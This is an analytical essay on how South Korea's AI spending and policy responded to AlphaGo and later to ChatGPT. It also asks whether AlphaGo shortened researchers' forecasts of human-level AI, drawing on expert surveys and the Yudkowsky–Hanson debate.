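The government had already budgeted 138.8 billion won for AI in 2016. That left about 861 billion of the announced trillion for the next four years, or 215 billion a year, 55% more than in 2016. If the budget had stayed at its 2016 level, the state would have spent 694 billion won over the five years. The announcement therefore added about 306 billion won, or roughly $260 million, a lot for one research field but less than a third of the announced total.

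Some reports gave a total of 3.5 trillion won, which included about 2.5 trillion that the government hoped companies would invest. The government could not guarantee that investment, and the companies might have made it anyway.

The best-known part of the plan was a research institute that the state and industry would run together. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) lists Samsung, LG Electronics, Naver and Hyundai Motor among the participants. The companies were to set it up near Seoul, and the state would then pay for its core research projects. The science ministry expected it to become the "pivot" of the country's AI research (GovInsider, *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*). *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* treats this as a long-established method. South Korean governments have directed money into chosen industries since the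 first five-year plan of 1962, and have pushed the big conglomerates to invest alongside them. The AlphaGo match was one reason the government chose AI as the next technology to support.

Some academics objected that the money was going to industry. Others thought the plan was a hasty reaction to headlines. The plan also came less than four weeks before a parliamentary election, when any government would want to look decisive. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post in 2017 that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" since the match, and that officials had not paid it much attention before.

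### Plans from before the match

South Korean researchers were working on AI policy before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. In August 2015 the state-run Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) began a study for the president's science advisory council on how to make the country more competitive in AI and turn research into business. ETRI's report is dated 16 December 2015, six weeks before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win, so the announcement could not have influenced the study. Three weeks before the Seoul match, ETRI researcher Kim Byung-woon submitted a paper on national AI policy to a Korean journal. He proposed better coordination within government, long-term basic research, help for companies bringing AI to market, changes to the law and more training.

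Ministers moved quickly after the match, though advice of this kind often leads nowhere. In May 2016 the government added "intelligence information", its term for AI and the data services around it, to its list of strategic industries. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reported commercial targets, with language and vision technology to be on the market by 2018 and AI to be in use at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. On 10 August a new science strategy council, which Park had promised in March, made AI one of five growth engines and gave it a project worth 768 billion won. A month earlier, China had left AI off its own list of research megaprojects.

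Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the state institute that evaluates science spending, said that ministries and companies then competed fiercely for the new grants. By his account, some added AI to existing industries, while others merely presented old projects as AI. Any later total for "AI spending" will therefore include work that the state would have funded under another name, so it is hard to tell how much of the trillion won was new money.

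Even so, the evidence that AlphaGo prompted the government to act is much stronger for South Korea than for China. South Korea's president said at the time that it had, and funding followed within days. Kim and his colleagues already had ideas, as American officials did in 1957, and the match gave ministers a reason to fund them.

### How the "fourth industrial revolution" took over

Korean policymakers came to organise policy around the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which was older than the match. The World Economic Forum had made it famous at its Davos meeting in January 2016, building on a German programme for automated factories called Industry 4.0. The phrase covered robots and the life sciences as well as AI, and Park used it for AI in her speech of 17 March. According to Sung and Hwang (2017, *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*), however, the match made ordinary Koreans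 familiar with the vocabulary. Mi-seon Maeng of Seoul National University later studied "AlphaGo shock" and "fourth industrial revolution" together as buzzwords (2018, *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*).

The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" also stayed in use after the president who had adopted it left office. The National Assembly impeached Park over a corruption scandal on 9 December 2016. Eighteen days later, with her powers suspended, the ministries jointly published a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society" in response to the fourth industrial revolution. The government had promised this plan earlier in the year, when the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* described it as a way to deal with AI's wider effects on society, alongside an industrial strategy. The Constitutional Court removed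 Park in March 2017. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, kept using the phrase and proposed a committee named after it.

In Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future*, written early in Moon's term, the Yonsei University professor Im Il complained that presidential candidates had used the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" to pass themselves off as experts on industry. A survey by the Hyundai Research Institute found that 90% of Korean firms knew little or nothing about the fourth industrial revolution, and about 70% were not preparing for it. Ahn Cheol-soo, a former software entrepreneur who ran against Moon, thought companies should lead and disliked the idea of a government committee.

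Korea Exposé also reported that nearly nine in ten South Koreans expected the fourth industrial revolution to shrink the job market, and that 76% feared for their own jobs. These figures date from about a year after the match, and without one from before March 2016, nobody can say how much of the fear came from AlphaGo. A program that only plays Go threatens very few jobs, so many people seem to have expected much broader changes. They could still have feared a different narrow system for each trade without believing in AGI.

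### What became of the institute?

According to SPRi, the state's software policy institute, the institute opened in October 2016, just as the scandal that ended Park's presidency was breaking. The institute outlasted her presidency, and in April 2019 its head, Kim Jin-hyung, was still giving talks under its name, which by then was the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI).

AIRI did not become the center of Korean research. When later governments wanted large AI projects, they turned directly to universities and companies. Bouncewatch's *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, an entry in a start-up database, lists a company with the same name and founding year, with 14 employees and products for finance and for animated characters. Such databases are often out of date, so the employee count is weak evidence.

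### The 2018 plan and the aims behind it

In May 2018 Moon's science ministry announced a plan to spend 2.2 trillion won by 2022. That is 440 billion won a year over five years, about twice the annual spending that Park's plan had implied for 2017 to 2020. The money would fund projects in defence, medicine and public safety, computing equipment, and six graduate schools of AI. The ministry wanted to train 5,000 new specialists, including 1,400 researchers and 3,600 data managers. The trade publication OpenGov Asia pointed out that the Chinese city of Tianjin had just announced funds about eight times as large. By then the ministry was comparing its budget with those of other countries and no longer citing AlphaGo. It conceded that South Korea was far behind China and the United States.

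Throughout these years officials talked about industry and growth, and hardly ever about general AI. The government's plan for the fourth industrial revolution up to 2022, translated by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, opens with the country's economic problems. The Bank of Korea expected the potential growth rate to fall from 3.7% in 2006–2010 to 2.8% in 2016–2020, and young people could not find work. The plan presented AI as one of the remedies. In 2019 Moon did speak of creating the "smartest yet most humanlike artificial intelligence", which sounds like AGI, but he planned to do this by linking AI with manufacturing and semiconductors, where Korean companies were already strong. The Government of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise promised to help companies make a profit. Its headline goal was to rise from tenth to third in a business school's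 ranking of digital competitiveness by 2030.

### After ChatGPT, a cut in research

South Korea was better prepared for ChatGPT than for AlphaGo. Naver, the country's main search company, had already introduced its own large language model in 2021. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the science ministry announced a plan for "hyperscale AI", the Korean term for very large models, with about 390 billion won in funding for that year.

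President Yoon Suk-yeol's government then cut state spending on research and development by 9.4% in 2024, to 26.5 trillion won, according to figures in the University of Seoul's *2026년도 R&D 예산 규모 및 전략* (2025). Yoon said he was targeting waste and vested interests in research funding, and his government still described AI as a strategic technology. At a forum in Seoul in the autumn of 2023, foreign correspondents asked a vice-minister how the country could compete in AI while spending less on science, as The Korea Times' *Foreign media question Korea's capability in AI after R&D budget cuts* reported. The ministry denied that the cuts would harm innovation.

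After Sputnik, the United States raised its spending on science. South Korea did the same on a small scale after AlphaGo, but it cut science spending in the first full budget it drew up after ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT frightened the South Korean government more than AlphaGo had.

### A national model and a great deal more money

The large sums came in 2025. In February, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Yoon's acting successor announced a project to build a world-class Korean language model. Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidency in June, expanded it into the independent foundation model project, or *Dokpamo*. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses.) In August the government chose five teams and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. In September it announced a National Growth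 Fund of 150 trillion won for high technology, with a special focus on AI (GRIP's *South Korea signals deregulation to attract investment in AI and strategic industries*). In October the science minister promised 200,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, within five years (Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025)).

Set beside the earlier pledges, these look enormous, but the sums cover different things:

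| When | Money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2016 match | 138.8 billion won for 2016 | State spending on AI |
| March 2016 | 1 trillion won by 2020 | State spending on AI, including the line above |
| May 2018 | 2.2 trillion won by 2022 | AI research and infrastructure |
| 2019 | 1.7 trillion won for 2020 | Data, networks and AI together |
| April 2023 | About 390 billion won for 2023 | Large models |
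| September 2025 | 150 trillion won over five years | High technology in general, with private money |
| 2026 budget | Nearly 10 trillion won for one year | AI across all ministries |

The last figure, 10 trillion won, is about seventy times the 2016 AI budget of 138.8 billion won. Part of the increase comes from a broader definition of AI spending, since almost any government programme can now include some AI, but relabelling alone can't explain it. The 10 trillion figure comes from Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble?*, which found that several ministries were competing to run the same projects, as Lee Dong-wook had found nine years earlier. The government had also exempted 14 projects from the usual feasibility studies. The increases have continued, and the 2027 budget plan gives the science ministry 29.6 trillion won, with AI projects featured most prominently, according to Money Today's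 *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026).

The big pledges came nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. In that time South Korea changed presidents, and DeepSeek showed that a country other than the United States could build a leading model. Either event would explain the timing better than ChatGPT's release does. The government's AI Action Plan for 2026–2028, published in February 2026, presents AI as the way back to economic growth and mentions the American and Chinese action plans of July 2025 as the competition. Chinese planners had given much the same reasons in 2017. ChatGPT gave the policy its goal, a national language model. Without it, or some other popular chatbot, few politicians would have thought that a medium-sized country needed one.

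Many Koreans doubt that it does. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, set out the critics' case before defending the project in *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유* (2026) ("Five reasons to keep going with Dokpamo and frontier AI"). The critics argue that American models are better, Chinese ones are cheaper, and ChatGPT already had 23.45 million monthly users in the country in April 2026, nearly half the population. The state has at least begun to use the models it paid for. In May the science ministry said a model from one of the teams, the start-up Upstage, would help review the research budget (The Asia Business Daily's *Government R&D Budget Review Led by AI with Upstage Participation* (2026)).

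The official aim is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and officials still explain it in industrial terms. Ha Jung-woo, a former head of AI at Naver and now vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, argued at a trade fair in October 2026 that the country needed to compete in electric power, chips, data centres, and AI for factories and robots, as well as build good models (Kim Dong-won, ZDNet Korea). Two weeks later he said South Korea had joined the leading AI nations thanks to its own models and its spending on computing, and that it next had to turn them into economic results (Jang Yu-mi, ZDNet Korea). In early 2025 the science ministry announced plans for a research programme on AGI, which nobody in Park's government had proposed. The programme remains a small part of a policy about growth, and the Action Plan's twelve areas range from "AI highways" (computing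 and data networks) to culture and defence.

### A law that began before ChatGPT

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Operators of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care and hiring, must manage the risks and provide for human oversight, and developers of the largest models also have safety duties. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The law also commits the state to promoting the industry.

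Members of the Assembly had been filing AI bills since 2020, before ChatGPT's release, and the Assembly spent years merging them. ChatGPT plainly shaped the text, since the rules on generative AI would have made little sense to most legislators in 2021. The politics of the law also fit the industrial policy around it. When President Lee rearranged his AI team in August 2026, he appointed Lee Hae-min, a former Google engineer who had led work on the Act in the Assembly, as AI secretary. Lee Seung-hyun, in a column on the reshuffle, treated the appointment as part of the drive for third place.

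### Ten years on

No poll seems to have asked Koreans which shock was greater. The tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match in 2026 prompted a lot of commentary, which generally treated the match as an important date. In April, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an audience in Seoul that the modern era of AI had begun there. Lee Sedol, who shared the platform, said that everything had changed after AlphaGo and that he had realised how narrow his view had been (The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026)). Google held the event and presented Lee with a plaque, so speakers were unlikely to credit ChatGPT, a rival's product.

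A few months earlier, a columnist for The Asia Business Daily had been less cheerful, arguing that the tenth anniversary of the "AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol moment" gave the country another golden opportunity, though it was entering the race for the top three late. Calling it another opportunity implies that South Korea did not use the first one very well. That is a harsh verdict on the trillion won, but an understandable one, since American and Chinese companies built the leading language models even though South Korea had the shock first.

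By Lee's own account, the larger surprise came after 2016. In *8 years later*, an article for Google's blog, he admitted that he had expected to beat AlphaGo easily. He retired in 2019, and he told the *New York Times* in 2024 that losing had meant his "entire world was collapsing" (The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*). Yet when Yeon Ji-an interviewed him in August 2026 for *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* ("I too lost my job to AI"), he said that he had left the match sure that AI would affect people's lives enormously, but had not guessed what form that would take. He recalled that image generators came first, in about 2018, then language models, and that the change was bigger than he had expected. He may misremember his expectations after ten years, but he had little reason to play down the match that made him famous around the world.

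In the same interview, Lee laughed as he called himself the first person to lose his job to AI. He had learned Go as an art without right answers, and now players studied with the answer sheet in front of them. He thought Go players had met AI about five years before everyone else, and he saw their experience spreading as more and more companies stopped hiring new graduates at all. In July he had told business leaders on Jeju island that AI would widen the gaps in society (Jo 2026, *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*). He again cited Go, where the strongest players had made the best use of the programs and pulled further ahead, according to the newspaper 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun).

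Lee Sedol told Yeon that he would still play the match again. He regretted knowing too little about AI in 2016 and not preparing properly.

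## Did AlphaGo shorten researchers' forecasts of human-level AI?

AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol and the people who wrote Go programs. In 2014 those programmers thought a machine was about ten years from beating a champion, and DeepMind did it in two. A few writers reasonably concluded that human-level AI was also closer than it looked, but most AI researchers apparently did not. Their median forecast stayed close to 2060 from 2016 until the summer of 2022. Nobody asked the same researchers before and after the match, so AlphaGo's own effect on their forecasts is unknown.

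### The win came years early

At a computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2014, a reporter for *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom when a machine would beat a top professional without a handicap of extra stones. Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest Go programs of the time. "I think maybe ten years," he said, and added that he did not like to make predictions. Programs then needed four extra stones against a professional, according to *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that reprints part of the *Wired* article. The reporter suspected that even ten years was too optimistic, and many Go players were not sure a machine would ever win without a handicap.

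Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, reached the same figure in his book *Superintelligence*, published that year. Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or grade, a year, and at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue (the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997), had also guessed about ten years. He was nearly right about the date but wrong about the method. He doubted that Monte Carlo techniques, which judge a move by playing out many random games from it, would matter much in a program able to beat the best players, but AlphaGo used them together with neural networks. One reader of the blog post came closer on the method when he asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), which is roughly what DeepMind later did.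 However, he expected the result to be weaker than existing programs.

The surprise came in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, rather than with the match against Lee in Seoul. David Fotland, the author of another Go program, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". *Human vs Machine*, a CNRS News article from France's national research organisation, reported that the field had not expected such progress for about another ten years. Forecasters who knew about Fan Hui's defeat then adjusted. On the eve of the first game against Lee, users of two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance, almost the same as in early February.

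Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, later recalled that "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, had given AlphaGo only about a 20% chance of winning. When someone looked up the figures from the two sites, he replied that he had meant a smaller group and that he had bet money at the time. He may be right about the smaller group, but the public figures show that forecasters leaned towards AlphaGo.

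AlphaGo's win also came early partly because DeepMind put more than a dozen leading researchers and a great deal of computing power on the problem, whereas the trend that Bostrom extended came from one or two people at a time working with ordinary computers. Miles Brundage, who was studying how to model progress in AI, pointed out that AlphaGo's playing strength varied widely with hardware alone, so comparing its strongest version with Crazy Stone exaggerated the advance in ideas. If he was right, much of the surprise came from a rich company's decision to take up a neglected game. That decision is weak evidence about when machines will match people at everything else, though the same company could decide to spend heavily on other problems.

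### Seven weeks after the match

The best evidence of what AI researchers thought after the match comes from a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, starting seven weeks after the last game in Seoul. It was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo people at every task, within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

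Two thirds of respondents thought machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. But the median career was only six years long, so its second half began in about 2013. Their answer therefore fits the whole boom in deep learning (the use of large neural networks) as well as it fits AlphaGo.

Because a machine had already beaten a Go champion, the organisers asked the harder question of when a program would beat the best players after playing only as many games as they had. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, about two thousand times as many as Lee Sedol, who had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The 42 researchers who received this question put it 17.6 years away, in about 2034. Researchers who gave such answers had not taken AlphaGo as proof that machines could learn as people do. Another group expected a machine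 to write a good high-school history essay in less than ten years.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account from the group that led the survey, gives another hint. The organisers asked what misunderstandings lay behind people's concerns about future risks from AI. Of the 74 researchers who described one, 13 said people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, and 9 said people underestimate how far away general abilities are. Only 2 thought people overestimate how far away strong AI is. These numbers are small, and the question invited criticism of people who worry about AI. Still, more of these researchers seem to have wanted to calm the public than to warn it.

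Levermore (2023) scored the survey's shorter-term forecasts seven years later. He judged that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. AlphaGo may have led them to expect too much progress in games, but that would be an effect on forecasts of narrow AI, not human-level AI.

The survey's most striking result was that respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. AlphaGo may have contributed to this gap, since the match was a much bigger event in East Asia, but the survey can't show that it did, because nobody had measured the gap before March 2016 and many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working elsewhere.

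The gap between Asian and North American forecasts also depends heavily on the question. For truck driving, the two groups' answers differed by less than half a year. Asian respondents asked when machines could do an AI researcher's job gave a median of 109 years, more than three times as long as other Asian respondents gave for machines that could do every task, including AI research.

### Were the forecasts different before AlphaGo?

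*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the best-known earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013. The survey contacted 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. People who had attended a conference on AGI in Oxford strongly influenced that figure, since they supplied 72 of the replies and their own median was 2040. The 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors had a median of 2050.

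Several later surveys included similar questions. A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh used nearly the same milestone as Grace and colleagues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey of machine learning researchers, and AI Impacts repeated its own survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

| When | Who answered | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
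|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| May–June 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2017 | Experts in AI and in robotics | Almost the same as in 2016 | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| Late 2019 | About 300 machine learning researchers | Machines do every or almost every task | 2060 |
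| Summer 2022 | Machine learning researchers | Same as in 2016 | About 2060 |

Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI were ten to twenty years later in the 2016 survey, after AlphaGo, than in the previous one, but the two surveys defined it differently. The earlier definition was a machine that does most professions as well as a typical person. The organisers of the 2016 survey deliberately chose a much stricter one, a machine that does everything better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts found the later dates surprising, given how much progress there had been between the surveys, but gave the change in definition as a likely reason. Respondents should have given later dates under the stricter definition even if their views hadn't changed, so their expectations could have shortened after AlphaGo without the surveys showing it.

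The wording of a question could easily outweigh any effect of one match. In 2016 the organisers asked some researchers when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This can't logically come later than HLMI, because occupations are only some of the tasks people do. Yet the combined forecast for it was 122 years, compared with 45 for HLMI. Answers to the direct question about HLMI were also inconsistent. Researchers asked when it would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, but those asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

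The choice of respondents matters almost as much. Müller and Bostrom also published answers from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the field. Of those who answered, 41% thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than fifty years. Mills reported in *AGI-11 survey* that nearly half of 60 respondents from an AGI conference five years later expected AGI before 2030. The researchers at the two conferences had chosen very different work, so we can learn little from the difference between their answers about what happened in AI between 2006 and 2011.

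A convincing test would have asked the same people the same question in, say, December 2015 and April 2016. Müller and Bostrom had suggested repeating their exact questionnaire later. *Forecasting AI Progress* came closest to such a test, resurveying in 2019 some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to mean much. These people had also first answered after the match, so comparing their answers can only show the effect of later developments, such as AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of the program that learned without human games.

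The surveys indicate that AlphaGo did not convince most machine learning researchers that human-level AI was near, since they put it 45 years away seven weeks later. The effect does not seem to have been delayed either, because the forecast date was still about 2060 in 2022. The first large change appeared in the 2023 survey.

### What the White House wrote

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the first of the Obama administration's three AI reports, described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. It reported a consensus among private-sector experts, shared by the council's technology committee, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the government's chief technology officer, Megan Smith, were slightly more careful,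 calling machines with broad, human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years.

The covering letter is closer to what researchers believed that summer. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and it is fair to call that very unlikely. The word "consensus" is harder to defend, because a footnote to the same sentence gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now, so some experts clearly did not think AGI was decades away.

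The footnote also cites the pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took forty years. The council called it "tempting but incorrect" to imagine much broader abilities on the strength of one task. It did not mention AlphaGo there or in its short history of AI, which includes Deep Blue, the quiz-playing computer Watson and self-driving cars. But seven months after the Seoul match, readers could easily apply the warning to AlphaGo.

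They also concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little influence on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified. Officials in Beijing and Seoul had mostly planned for narrow AI without discussing the alternative, whereas those in Washington discussed it and set it aside.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

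Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, reacted very differently. When DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat in January 2016, he wrote that it was a sign that the time left before AGI might be short, unlike Deep Blue or robotic cars.

He explained his reasons more fully in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. When a computer does something impressive, he argued, we learn about both computers and the task. Deep Blue mostly showed that a machine can play superb chess with techniques that don't carry over to much else, whereas AlphaGo's designers had applied fairly general learning methods to Go. Yudkowsky also thought that if people use a powerful general learning ability anywhere, they use it in Go. Since a program had now matched that ability with neural networks and a huge amount of computing power,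 he concluded that human learning was less impressive, and easier to reproduce, than he had believed.

A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo*, an online discussion of the announcement, replied that this argument "proves too much". People could have made it when programs beat professionals at draughts or chess, because searching through huge numbers of possible moves was once thought to be the foundation of intelligence. They could also have made it when Go programs reached strong amateur level, since amateurs and professionals have the same kind of brain.

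Yudkowsky's distinction between general and specialised techniques deals fairly well with chess. It is less convincing for the earlier Go programs, because the Monte Carlo search that made Crazy Stone strong was also fairly general. AlphaGo took a big step by adding learned judgement to that search, but the difference was one of degree. His argument is therefore a reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner, but it gives no way to estimate how much sooner. He admitted this, writing that if we could watch a thousand Earths, we might find that AGI reliably follows a computer's victory at Go within ten years, but that nobody actually knows. He never published dates for AGI both before and after the match, so we cannot say how many years AlphaGo took off his forecast, even though his is the clearest case of someone updating on it.

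### AlphaGo Zero and the argument with Hanson

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules of Go and learned only by playing against itself, whereas earlier versions had trained on human games. After three days it was better than any human player. It used one neural network instead of two and ran on four of Google's specialised chips.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) saw AlphaGo Zero as support for his side of an old disagreement with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for a very fast rise in which a single AI system overtakes everyone else. Hanson thought this was unlikely because he expected a capable AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts. Different companies would develop these and sell them to each other, so no single project could get far ahead. Yudkowsky put more weight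 on a system's basic design, and thought that one good design might beat all that accumulated knowledge.

AlphaGo Zero's designers discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and the program improved. A single laboratory built it without buying parts from specialist companies. In about two years, Go programs went from losing to professionals to being far out of their reach. None of them did this by redesigning itself, the mechanism Yudkowsky had mainly relied on in the debate. He argued that if progress could be this fast without self-improvement, Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress looked weak. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go suits a program that learns by playing itself. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, which was faster than even he had expected.

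Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could advance quickly in a narrow field. The disagreement was about whether one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and AlphaGo Zero could do only one of them. He saw it as another of the simple, general tools with superhuman performance that computer scientists had been inventing for decades, such as software that sorts lists or fits statistical models, and he expected more of them. But engineers solve most real problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, and he thought AGI would need similar complexity. He estimated that at past rates, progress averaged over all fields might take centuries to reach human level.

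Hanson is right that progress in Go does not measure progress in general. His comparison with sorting is less persuasive, because a sorting program has no complicated human expertise to replace. Go programmers had spent decades building complicated systems from expert knowledge, and a simpler system then beat them all. This is some evidence that complexity is not always necessary, though it comes from one unusually tidy game. Several readers made this objection under his reply, and one suggested a better test, whether AI systems would keep getting more capable over many years without getting more complicated. Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

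Language models later provided a test of this kind. In a comment added to Yudkowsky's post years later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of its argument also fitted GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had taken a simple standard design, added a lot of computing power and beaten many specialised programs. That supports Yudkowsky's view on design, but these models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, the accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without and that Hanson had thought essential. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had really predicted this combination of a simple design and human knowledge.

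Their exchange was mainly about how fast AI would improve and how many organisations would share in the progress. These questions are separate from when AGI will arrive, so someone could agree with Yudkowsky on both and still expect AGI in 2061.

### The sceptics' case

Most critics denied that AlphaGo had much to do with AGI. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) praises the program as monumental work but places Go in the easiest class of AI problems, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a computer can easily play and score millions of games. Few tasks outside games meet these conditions. Tsang (2017), in *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence*, called AlphaGo only a small step towards AGI.

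In a 2018 paper, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a prominent critic of deep learning, argued that DeepMind had overstated how little it built into AlphaGo Zero. He pointed out that the program's designers had given it a method for searching through moves as well as the rules. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the program had replaced centuries of human knowledge by learning alone, but does not refute it, because the search method contains no Go strategy and works for other games too.

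The sceptics and Yudkowsky were to some extent answering different questions. Tsang thought AlphaGo was a small step compared with everything that remained to be done, while Yudkowsky thought it was a large one compared with what he had expected, and they can both be right. A surprisingly large step justifies a shorter forecast only if one also has some idea of how much remains to be done, and none of them claimed to know that.

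### Could any event have done it?

Yudkowsky goes further in his essay on fire alarms, predicting that no event short of AGI will settle whether AGI is near. He begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it socially acceptable to leave. AlphaGo was more like the smoke, because a sensible person could always say that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought.

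Yudkowsky did not expect experts to sound the alarm either. He noted that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cited the 2016 survey, giving its results as 44 years for all tasks and 121 years for all occupations, and took the gap as a sign that respondents had no way to estimate the numbers they gave.

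Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, and Simon's prediction about chess, selected for the White House report, errs in the opposite direction. Together they suggest that experts are bad at dating breakthroughs, and that we should give little weight to either "decades away" or "soon". The gap in the survey is better evidence because it comes from several hundred researchers who answered in the same weeks. It also suggests another reason forecasts stayed stable after AlphaGo, which is that researchers may have had no real model behind their dates for a surprise in Go to change.

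An AGI Sputnik moment in Goertzel and Pitt's sense requires the prospect of AGI to become broadly evident before AGI arrives. If Yudkowsky was right, that is impossible. AlphaGo fits his prediction well, because he took it as a sign and most researchers did not. But he also assumed that an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation" would already be an AGI. ChatGPT struck many people as smart in conversation when OpenAI released it in 2022, but few of them thought it was an AGI.

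## Did ChatGPT shorten forecasts, or had they already moved?

Forecasts of when AGI would arrive became much shorter between early 2022 and late 2023, but different groups changed theirs at different times. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus shortened theirs mostly in the spring and summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI researchers still gave a date of about 2060 that summer, but had moved it to 2047 by the autumn of 2023. Several famous scientists announced in 2023 that they had changed their minds, and governments held a summit on the dangers of advanced AI that November. ChatGPT can't explain the earlier shift on Metaculus, and its effect on the later changes is hard to measure because GPT-4 came out only fifteen weeks after it.

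### The Metaculus record

Metaculus pools predictions from anyone who signs up and scores their accuracy. Since 2020 it has run two questions about AGI. For "weak AGI", a single system must pass a Turing test (convince a judge in conversation that it is a person), do the mathematics in the American college entrance exam, explore the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explain how it does these things. For "strong AGI", it must also pass as a person through two hours of questions from a judge trying to expose it, show expert knowledge in many fields and have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car. Neither question existed in 2016, so there is no similar record for AlphaGo.

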